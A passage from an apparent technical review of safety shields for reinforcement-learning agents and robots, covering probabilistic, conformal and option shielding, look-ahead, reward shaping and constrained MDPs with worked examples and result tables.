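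The shield reduces the overall chance of a crash from 41 percent to 24 percent. That is still very high, since under these rules the car would not crash at all if it braked. The shield gives an action a probability of zero only if the program is certain that the action is unsafe. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a deliberate difference from shields that block actions, because an agent can learn from occasional unsafe actions. A robot that learned this way on a pavement would endanger pedestrians.

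Yang and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training objective, a *safety loss* equal to −log P(safe) for the shielded policy, weighted by a coefficient α. In the example the loss is 0.27, and it falls to zero as the policy becomes completely safe. Over time it trains the learner itself to avoid risky actions, so the shield has less to correct. In tests with imperfect sensors, the best results usually came with α between 0.1 and 1, while α = 5 made the agents earn much less reward and usually led to more rule violations.

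### Did the probabilities help?

The experiments used three kinds of game, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars and must not step into a fire. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the agent drives round a track and must stay off the grass. Yang and colleagues compared PPO without a shield, a yes/no shield modelled on VSRL, and their own probabilistic shield. Both shields had the same rules and sensors, but the yes/no shield had to round each reading to 0 or 1. For example, it would round fire readings of 0.6 and 0.4 on two sides of the agent to 1 and 0, and so let the agent step towards the side with a 40 percent chance of fire.

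The imperfect sensors were neural networks that read the picture. They were more than 99 percent accurate on a check of 100 images, but an agent in Stars reads four sensors at each of 600,000 steps, so an error rate of 1 percent would give it 24,000 wrong readings.

The table shows violations during training with these sensors, averaged over five runs. The researchers rescaled the counts to run from 0 to 1, using a range they chose for each game.

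| Game | No shield | Yes/no shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, actions always work | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, actions sometimes fail | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

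Yang and colleagues report that violations with the probabilistic shield were 51.3 percent lower than without a shield and 24.5 percent lower than with the yes/no shield. These percentages seem to be differences on the 0-to-1 scale, although the averages in the table give slightly smaller differences, of about 0.46 and 0.23. The same averages give relative reductions of 58 and 41 percent, so the effect is larger than reported. The agents with the probabilistic shield also earned slightly more reward on average than the other two groups.

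It is less clear that the improvement has anything to do with unreliable sensors. Nearly three quarters of the advantage over the yes/no shield comes from Car Racing, where the main problem was that the rules do not account for the car's speed. For example, they forbid accelerating or steering left when there is grass on the left and none on the right, but a fast car can obey them and still slide onto the grass. Even with perfect sensors, the yes/no shield caused 31 percent more violations there than no shield at all (0.755 against 0.575). Yang and colleagues explain that when the sensors do not capture inertia, an agent has to act a little unsafely to learn how the car behaves, and a strict shield prevents this.

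This result doesn't contradict the safety theorem of Hunt and colleagues, because rules that leave out momentum violate the theorem's assumption about the model of motion. A rule that includes speed, like the braking inequality, would have been a fairer comparison.

The yes/no shield also did no worse with imperfect sensors (an average of 0.55) than with perfect ones (0.58). Yang and colleagues argue that rounding the readings harms safety, but with sensors this good, any harm was too small to show up in the averages. Their experiments support probabilistic shields more strongly when the rules are incomplete than when the robot sees badly.

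On a street, the shield would depend heavily on the accuracy of the detector's probabilities. If the detector gives a pedestrian in dark clothes a probability of 0.01, the shield calculates a 0.991 probability that accelerating is safe and hardly intervenes. Using probabilities helps when the detector is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong. The program also treats the sensor readings as independent, whereas fog or a dirty lens would spoil several at once. Later work by members of the same group, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), instead extends the shield to longer sequences of actions, and its simulations assume correct rules and noise-free sensors.

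### Allowing for every plausible situation

When the detector is uncertain, it can also report several possible situations, and the robot may then take only actions that are safe in all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction. The designer chooses a probability, such as 95 percent, and the detector returns a set of states that contains the true one at least that often, as long as the robot's surroundings resemble the test data.

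Suppose the grid robot's detector can't tell whether a pedestrian is in the next cell to the north or to the east. Moving up could be unsafe, and so could moving right, so the rules forbid both and the robot may go left, go down or stay. If the pedestrian could be on any side, the robot may only stay. This approach keeps the yes/no form of the original rules. It also removes the worst feature of the probabilistic shield, because an action that is dangerous in any plausible situation has no chance of being chosen.

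The drawback is that the robot often has no allowed action. Scarbro and colleagues simulated an aircraft steering along a taxiway with the help of a camera, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft. The aircraft moves forward at every step, so it can't wait for a better view. When the researchers raised the required probability from 95 to 99 percent or more, the aircraft left the safe area less often but got stuck much more often, because no action was safe in every state on the list.

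A robot can narrow down the possibilities by remembering what it saw before. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) measure how often the detector gives each answer in each true state. Because the test data are limited, they estimate each rate as a range instead of a single number. After every observation, the shield updates its estimate of how likely each state is and judges an action by the worst case within the ranges.

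Their worked example fits the delivery robot well. Suppose the path is either clear or blocked by a pedestrian, and the robot puts the chance that it is clear at between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports "clear" 70 to 90 percent of the time when the path is clear, and 20 to 40 percent of the time when it is blocked. It now reports "clear". In the worst case, the chance that the path really is clear becomes

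0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and in the best case it becomes 0.87. If the shield requires at least 0.6, it goes by the lower figure and blocks the move. If nothing has moved and the detector reports "clear" a second time, the worst case rises to 0.67 and the robot may go.

This calculation treats the second report as new evidence, but a camera that misses a dark coat once will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later, so the second report may add little. The guarantee also weakens as the robot takes more steps. If each action is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the guaranteed chance of getting through 20 steps safely is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

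Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches in the taxiing task, with each shield at the setting that gave the fewest failures. With the conformal shield, 12.5 percent of runs failed and 85.5 percent got stuck. With the shield that remembers, 32 percent failed and 46 percent got stuck. Neither would be acceptable on a real taxiway. In another task, where one observation almost identifies the state, the shields they tested hardly differed and nearly all runs were safe, so a better detector would help the taxiing aircraft more than any of these shields.

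### Tests on real robots

Some robots can follow safety rules without identifying the objects around them. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) use a large neural network to interpret the camera image and the instructions, but base the safety rules on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. If the lidar detects an object 30 centimetres straight ahead, the robot may not move forward, whether the object is a dog or a lamp post. A mistake by the neural network cannot remove an obstacle from the lidar measurements.

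A second, very small network chooses the action, using the distances and a summary from the large network. It is small enough for a program to work out in advance where its choices are safe, whatever the summary contains. For the real robot, its choices were shown to be safe for 77.1 percent of the possible inputs, and the shield checked the actions for the rest.

The robot, a wheeled Hello Robot Stretch 2, drove through a real indoor space 18 times with the shield and had no collisions. Without the shield, it collided in 27.8 percent of episodes. Eighteen episodes are too few to rule out occasional collisions with the shield. The robot reached its goal in 61.1 percent of episodes both with and without the shield. In simulation, however, making one version of the system safer lowered its success rate from 80.1 to 68.2 percent.

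Lidar can also miss things. The simulated version of this robot used 11 beams across the half-circle in front of it. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, so a thin post could stand between them. The robot also can't tell a cyclist from a lamp post by distance alone. Corsi and colleagues note that their rules cannot express requirements that depend on what an object is, such as not putting a glass cup down near the edge of a table.

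*WAtcher* (2026) includes almost exactly this case in its tests of a real robot arm. The researchers staged three hazards in 20 arrangements each: a bottle in the arm's path, a cup near the edge of the table, and an approach that was too low. They also ran 60 arrangements without a hazard to count false alarms. One guard checked depth measurements, and another was a learned model called Safe-Guard.

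| | No guard | Depth check | Safe-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle in the path | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Cup near the edge | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Approach too low | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| All hazards | 43 of 60 | 19 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| False alarms | none possible | 9 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

The depth check prevented more than half of the accidents and was least effective with the cup, as expected of a guard that measures distances. The learned guard did better on every hazard and raised fewer false alarms. With it, the arm completed 44 of the 60 hazardous tasks, compared with 18 without any guard. But the learned guard still missed one hazard in ten, and people can't read its rules to predict which hazards it will miss.

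## How many steps ahead must a rule look?

Even a robot with perfect sensors can obey its rules at every step and still crash. Suppose the delivery robot drives down a passage that ends in a wall and is too narrow to turn round in. At each step it picks a new speed, at most one above or below its current speed, and moves that many cells. Its only rule forbids any speed greater than the number of free cells ahead. The robot starts at rest with ten free cells and speeds up every time:

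| Step | New speed | Free cells before the move | Free cells after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All four moves obey the rule. But at the fifth step, the robot can slow only to 3 and has no free cells left, so every action ends in a collision. After step 3, it could still have slowed to 2, then to 1, and stopped with one free cell left.

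### Dead ends and the states that remain

A *dead end* is a state in which the robot has not yet collided but can no longer avoid it. A program can find all of them by elimination:

1. Start with every state that is not a collision.
2. Remove each state in which every action leads to a collision or to a state that has already gone.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

For the robot in the passage, the table shows the round in which each state disappears:

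| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | safe |

The fourth round removes nothing, so the program stops. The remaining states form an *invariant set*, meaning that each has at least one action that leads to another member, so the robot can stay in the set forever.

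The round numbers also show how far ahead a rule has to look. At speed 4 with five free cells, the robot can slow to 3 and then to 2 without a collision, but it hits the wall on the third step. To keep the robot out of that state, a rule must also count the step that leads into it, so it must look four steps ahead. If the robot's top speed were 5, the rule would have to look five steps ahead.

Once the program has computed the set, the shield can go back to checking one step at a time, permitting an action if the next state belongs to the set. On this grid, a state belongs to the set if the robot has at least v(v − 1)/2 free cells at speed v, which is its braking distance. The braking rule for real robots works the same way but uses a formula instead of the table.

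### A game against the surroundings

Unlike a wall, a pedestrian may do any of several things after the robot has chosen its action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) treat this as a game between the agent and its surroundings. Their program needs a specification in linear temporal logic and an *abstraction*, a simplified model of everything the surroundings might do. The abstraction contains no probabilities and omits anything irrelevant to safety.

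The agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. To find the states from which it can win, the program uses the same elimination as before, with a stricter test for staying in the set W:

W ← {s in W : some action leads back into W, whatever the surroundings do}

The shield then permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to a state in W. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield keeps the agent safe. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, because it forbids an action only if the surroundings could then force a violation.

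One of their examples is a tank that holds 100 litres of water. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. A rule that looked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 97 litres. The shield forbids opening it above 93, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, enough for three seconds of outflow. The program derived both limits, which were not in the specification, by solving a game with 602 states.

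Temporal logic can also express rules about duration. In one grid world, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The program enforces this limit by adding a step counter to the state. A rule about present relations alone has no such counter.

The delivery robot would need a carefully chosen specification. If the abstraction lets pedestrians walk in any direction, the robot cannot win when the specification is "never collide", since someone can always walk into it while it stands still. It can win if the specification requires only passive safety, meaning that the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens. The abstraction must also be right. If a cyclist does something that the abstraction rules out, this counts as a win for the robot in the game, but the guarantee no longer applies.

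In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise round a block in a space of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. A car heading straight for a wall therefore needed 12 steps and more than 20 pixels to turn parallel to it, so a one-step rule would have reacted far too late. The shield, which took two seconds to build, used a list of the sides on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The car with the shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

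### When every action carries some risk

On wet cobbles, any movement might end in a slide. A shield that forbids every action with some chance of a collision could leave the robot with almost nothing to do. A *probabilistic shield* instead permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold δ, where

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h − 1)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and h is the look-ahead. V(s′, h − 1) is the probability of a violation within the remaining h − 1 steps if the agent takes the safest action at each step. The look-ahead can also be unlimited.

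*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* packages this calculation in a Python library, TempestPy. It comes with MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. Using them takes three steps:

1. A single command translates the grid world into a model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems.
2. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state, once, before training starts. The user supplies the event to avoid and the threshold, for example a risk of at most 0.05 within 15 steps.
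3. During training, a wrapper around the grid world tells the learner at each step which actions it may choose.

On the lava grid, the agent slipped with probability 0.1 on slippery cells, and the researchers tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Both shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava. Agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training and committed only a few violations, which the thresholds allow. On the grid with a pursuer, the researchers set the threshold to zero and modeled the pursuer as always making the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept away from the pursuer.

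These grids have to be small because TempestPy lists every state individually. The 10-by-10 grid with five pedestrians, described at the start, already has about 7.2 billion states.

### A limit on each action or on the whole journey?

A threshold of 0.2 for each action does not keep the risk of the whole journey below 0.2. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, adapted here to a delivery robot. The robot's route ends at a crossing with an unavoidable 10 percent chance of a collision. At each of two earlier points, the robot can take a short cut that carries another 10 percent chance of a collision or a longer path that carries no risk.

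The calculation assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible after the first short cut, so the risk of taking it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the shield permits it. The risk at the second short cut is also 0.19, and the shield permits that too. A robot that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

A shield could keep track of the risk already taken and block the second short cut. But even a perfect record of the robot's path doesn't show what its policy would have done on other paths. Suppose that traffic sends the robot left or right at a junction with equal probability. On each side, one action is safe and another certainly causes a collision, and the probability of a collision during the journey must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the unsafe action on only one side stays within this limit, whichever side it is. To permit both such policies, the shield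 must allow the unsafe action on each side, so it also permits a policy that takes the unsafe action on both sides and always collides.

Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. They therefore describe several compromises. An "optimistic" shield assumes the safest behaviour on the paths not taken. In their tests it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it can't guarantee the limit. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst behaviour on those paths and guarantees the limit, but it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. A shield can also start with only the safest actions and add choices from earlier episodes, as long as the worst-case total stays within the limit.

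### When nobody knows the probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem at the junction by making the agent decide in advance how to divide a *violation budget* among the possible next states. With a budget of 0.5, it can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. It may then be reckless on the left but must be safe on the right.

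Their main concern is that designers rarely know how likely a robot is to slip. Their program samples each action many times in a simulator and calculates a range for each probability, with 95 percent confidence that all the ranges contain the true values. The shield then assumes the worst values within those ranges. In tests on three kinds of environment, shields that used single best estimates frequently exceeded the permitted risk when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields that used ranges stayed within the limit, but their rewards were lower until the number of samples grew. With too few samples, the ranges could be so wide that no shield met the requirement. The safety figures come from only 15 test episodes per training run, too few to detect small differences in risk.

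A robot without a simulator has to learn the probabilities while it operates. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Their program counts outcomes during training and builds a new shield every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield treats unexplored actions as dangerous, so the agent may never collect the data that would show them to be safe. The agent therefore takes 5 percent of its steps at random, ignoring the shield. On a real pavement, these steps would bring back the collisions caused by epsilon-greedy exploration.

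Brorholt and colleagues also varied the look-ahead while keeping everything else the same, which gives the most direct evidence on how far ahead a shield must look. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a higher-reward but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In Gravity, the agent collects rewards near a well that may drag it in. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions, and "unsafe" is the share of episodes with a violation under the final policy.

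| Look-ahead | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield. The agent makes its only real choice at the start, and by the time the shield can detect the danger, the agent cannot turn back. A 40 percent risk spread evenly along the road would have crossed the shield's 5 percent threshold within about ten steps, so most of the danger must lie near the end. In Gravity, each increase in look-ahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward. In a third environment, which simulates an aircraft avoiding another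 plane in episodes of 20 steps, the results stopped changing once the look-ahead covered the whole episode.

How far ahead a rule must look depends on how long a bad decision can take to cause harm. A delivery robot may need to look only a few seconds ahead to brake for a pedestrian, but minutes ahead when deciding whether to enter a long tunnel without a passing place.

Not knowing the probabilities also lowered the reward. In Gravity, a shield using the true probabilities gave a reward of 19.86, with 4.5 percent of episodes unsafe. The learned shield with a look-ahead of 100 steps was about as safe, but the reward was less than half as large.

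### Keeping a way out

A robot arm has continuous positions and speeds, so a program cannot list its states one by one. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, check a single escape route instead. They first train a *backup policy* whose only task is to avoid obstacles. While the robot learns its real task, each step runs as follows:

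1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. A physics simulator plays out this action, followed by N steps of the backup policy.
3. If the simulation contains no collision, the robot carries out the proposed action.
4. If it does contain one, the robot takes the backup policy's action instead. This action continues an escape route that an earlier simulation found to be clear.

The robot avoids all collisions if it starts from a state with a clear escape route, the simulation matches reality, and the program finds a new clear route at least every N + 1 steps. In the narrow passage, the backup policy would be full braking. At speed 4 with five free cells, the collision occurs only in the third braking step, so N must be at least 3 for the simulation to detect it.

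If the route ends with the robot at rest in a place that nothing can reach, the program doesn't need to look further ahead. But in one of Kiemel and colleagues' test environments, balls fly at the arm from random directions, so no resting position stays safe. N, the number of steps simulated, would ideally be infinite, but longer simulations take more computing time, and the simulator cannot predict where the next ball will come from.

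Kiemel and colleagues therefore replaced the simulation with a neural network that estimates the chance of a collision from earlier runs of the backup policy. The network's computing time does not grow with N, but its mistakes are a new source of collisions. With this method, the robot learned reaching and basketball tasks at a low risk of collision, and the method ran in real time on a real arm.

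### What longer look-ahead costs

Looking further ahead also takes more computation for shields based on logical rules. Yang and colleagues extended their probabilistic shield from one step of look-ahead to four. The shield makes riskier actions less likely. Looking two steps ahead in Pacman, for example, requires sensors that detect ghosts two cells away. The program then compiles the rules into a circuit, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that computes the safety of each action.

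| Look-ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation, seconds | Evaluation, seconds | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 steps | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | not given | not given |

Return and violations are on scales from 0 to 1. Looking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations by 30 percent and increased the agent's return. Most of the gain came from the second step. Compilation happens only once, so evaluation time matters more. At 1 m/s, the delivery robot would travel 66 centimetres during a three-step evaluation and more than 27 metres during a four-step one. If each of the 600,000 training steps needed one evaluation, training would take over four days with a three-step lookahead and about 190 days with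 a four-step one.

### Judging a whole manoeuvre

Ascari and colleagues avoid this growth by learning the safety of an entire manoeuvre, called an *option*. An option o consists of the states in which the agent may begin it, a policy that chooses the actions along the way, and a probability β(s) that it ends on reaching state s. For the delivery robot, "drive north to the next junction" could be one option.

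Their method, *probabilistic option shielding*, starts from the same one-step safety probabilities as Yang and colleagues' shield. It defines the safety of an option as

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · … ]

The product runs over all the steps of the option, starting from s₀ = s, and E averages over the ways the option might unfold. If the drive takes three steps with safety probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the option is safe with probability 0.72. A one-step shield would check only the first step and detect no danger.

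The average depends on how the world behaves, which the agent does not know. Ascari and colleagues therefore rewrite the definition so that it refers to one step at a time:

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o))]

The option is safe if the current step is safe and either the option ends there or the rest of it is safe. In the three-step drive, the last step gives 0.8, the last two give 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and all three give 1 × 0.72 = 0.72. Ascari and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution if no option can last longer than N steps. Applying the equation N times reaches that solution from any starting values.

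A *critic*, either a table or a neural network, learns the solution from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the option in state s towards this target:

y = P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · current estimate for s′)

Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way to its target with each update. On the last step of the drive, the target is 0.8, so the estimate rises to 0.53. As the agent repeats the drive, the danger at the end of the street gradually affects the estimates for its beginning. The one-step shield has already computed P(safe | s, a), so the critic needs no further logical reasoning. The critic can also learn from data that the agent collected under a different policy, because the safety of an option does not depend on how often the agent chooses it. The shield then reweights options the way the one-step shield reweights actions.

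### Tests in a simulated city

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had four options, one for driving to the next junction in each direction. In half of the episodes it was school time, and pedestrians stood on the shortest route to the goal. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and they averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds. They trained the critic either beforehand or online, together with the policy.

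On the smaller map, of 23 by 23 cells, the agent repeated its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of taking the one it had chosen, which imitates inertia. An agent that drives up to a pedestrian and then tries to stop will hit them 30 percent of the time. If it tries to stop with one free cell left, a collision takes two repeats in a row, and the probability falls to 9 percent. With two free cells, it falls to 2.7 percent. The one-step shield had sensors only for the four neighbouring cells, so it could not react until the agent was right next to the pedestrian.

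All the agents learned to reach the goal on this map almost optimally. Compared with one-step shielding, option shielding reduced violations by 98 percent with a pretrained critic and by 75 percent with a critic that learned online. Ascari and colleagues do not state whether the 98 percent figure includes violations during pretraining, so the 75 percent figure is a better guide for a robot with no prior training. The comparison somewhat favours option shielding because the one-step rules treat stopping as always safe, which is false on a map with inertia.

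The larger map, of 43 by 43 cells, had no inertia but included a military zone that the agent was never allowed to enter. At school time, the safe route was a long detour. The agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal, so its low count is not very informative. The pretrained critic brought violations close to zero. With the online critic, the agent committed 87 percent fewer violations than an agent with the same options and no shield.

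The extra computing time was small. On the map with inertia, 100,000 training steps took 126 seconds with the one-step shield, 111 seconds with a pretrained neural critic and 193 seconds with an online critic.

These tests assume noise-free sensors, and the researchers supplied the four options themselves. The critic's only inputs were the agent's coordinates and whether it was school time, so it learned that certain streets of one city are dangerous at certain times. It would have to start again in another city, where a rule about anything close and ahead would still apply. The shield also acts only when the agent chooses an option. If a child stepped into the street halfway through a drive, the shield would not stop the agent before the next junction, so the agent would still need a rule that checks every step.

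## How does blocking an action differ from penalising it?

All the methods so far change which actions the robot carries out. A designer could instead let the robot take any action and change its reward to penalise unsafe events. Nikonova et al. and Hunt et al. both call this "reward shaping". In the term's strict sense, though, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and so cannot make it safer. Other researchers keep the reward as it is and limit the expected amount of harm.

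### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what a designer can add to the reward without changing which policy is best. In their method, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For each move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

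To see why this is harmless, add up the extra rewards over a whole journey through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The same holds from any state s onwards, so each action value Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

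Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets the potential to −10 next to a pedestrian and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99. The robot receives a penalty of 9.9 for driving up to the pedestrian. If it drives away one step later, it receives a reward of 10, which is worth 9.9 after discounting and cancels the penalty. The penalty is also cancelled if the robot runs the pedestrian over and the episode ends, because the potential after the end of an episode has to be zero. Strict shaping therefore cannot forbid anything that the original reward favours.

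Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition to the reward can change the best policy in some environment. They trace several well-known bugs to such additions. For example, a robot that earns a bonus for every metre it moves towards the door, and loses nothing for moving away, can collect bonuses forever by driving back and forth.

Strict shaping can change how fast an agent learns. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a cart that balances a pole. If the only signal is a penalty for crashing, the agent can't tell other states apart until it has crashed often enough for the penalty to affect its estimates of their value. With a potential that falls as the pole tips over, the agent learns much sooner that tipping is bad. Similarly, shaping could help the delivery robot learn caution after fewer collisions, but only if its reward already makes caution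 the best policy.

### The price of a collision

The robot never gets a penalty back, so a penalty can change the best policy if it is large enough. Suppose the robot can choose between a short route worth 10, with a collision risk of 0.01, and a safe route worth 9. With a penalty of p for each collision, the short route is worth 10 − 0.01p on average, and the robot prefers the safe route only if p is more than 100. If the risk is 0.001, the penalty must exceed 1,000. In general, the penalty has to satisfy

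p > (reward gained by taking the risk) / (probability of a collision)

The table compares a fixed penalty of 200 with a rule that forbids the short route:

| Collision risk on the short route | Penalty must exceed | Choice with a penalty of 200 | Choice with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | safe route | safe route |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | short route | safe route |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | short route | safe route |

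The designer rarely knows the risk in advance, and the penalty needed also depends on the task. If an urgent parcel makes the short route worth 20, the penalty needed at a risk of 0.01 rises from 100 to 1,100. Hunt and colleagues add that it is very hard to set the right trade-off between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency.

A rule needs no exchange rate because it removes the action before the robot compares rewards. It still needs numbers such as the distance that counts as "close", but these depend on the robot's speed and brakes, not on how urgent the parcel is. The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the robot gives up one unit of reward on every trip to prevent one collision in a million trips. That may be reasonable to avoid hitting a child, but not to avoid brushing against a hedge.

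Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) observe in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* that low collision penalties can make a robot reckless, while high ones can discourage it from exploring. The rewards in their maze task show how this happens. The agent earns 10 for reaching a target and loses 10 for hitting the border or a hole, and either event ends the episode. It also loses a small amount at every step, but it loses only 2 in total if it stands still for all 100 steps at a distance of 1 from the target.

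If we ignore the small costs along the way, trying to reach the target is better than standing still only if the agent succeeds more than 40 percent of the time. With a penalty of 100, it would have to succeed 89 percent of the time, and with a penalty of 1,000, almost 99 percent. An untrained agent succeeds far less often, so it may learn to stand still and never get the practice it needs.

Pham and colleagues constrained the agent's movements instead. A neural network learned from 500 human demonstrations which movements were acceptable, and a program replaced each unacceptable movement with the nearest acceptable one. The constrained agent earned higher rewards than the unconstrained agent at both the start and the end of training.

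A larger penalty doesn't always make agents more careful. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), agents had to avoid pillars, and each step in contact with one carried a penalty of only 0.2. The researchers raised this penalty to 5 and then to 10, and trained ten agents with each. The agents' distance from the pillars changed only partially and unreliably. A reward term based on a repelling field around each pillar produced a safety margin in every training run. The "potential" in the title refers to this field, and doesn't by itself make the term shaping in the strict sense. The researchers can't rule out that an even larger penalty would have worked.

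### A limit instead of a price

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps reward and harm separate. Each step has a reward and also a *cost*, such as 1 for touching an obstacle. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

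The designer now chooses d, the amount of harm to tolerate, and no longer has to put a price on it. Many training methods then search for the price automatically. They maximise the return minus λ times the cost, where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ is an adjustable penalty. A simple version updates it after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − d))

If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the step size is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. Once the robot's behaviour brings the cost below 25, λ falls again. The policy takes time to respond to each change, so λ can overshoot and the cost can swing back and forth across the limit. Hazra and colleagues report that such methods tend to oscillate and violate their constraints.

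A designer can also use a fixed penalty on the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, generally needs its weight to grow without bound to match the constraint exactly. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can match it with a finite weight. For the penalty that Hazra and colleagues propose, their theorem requires a weight at least as large as the best value of λ, which is unknown until the problem is solved. Choosing a very large weight to make sure it is sufficient can make the learning updates noisier and the policy too cautious.

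Even a method that meets its limit may allow a lot of harm. Hazra and colleagues set the limit on average cost per episode to 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of test tasks, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps. *SB-TRPO* (2025) counts touching hazards, displacing them and leaving the safe region as costs in its navigation tasks. If each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, a robot can spend one step in 40 touching hazards and still count as safe. Because the limit applies to the average, a robot also meets it if it touches a hazard at every step of one episode and incurs no cost in 39 others.

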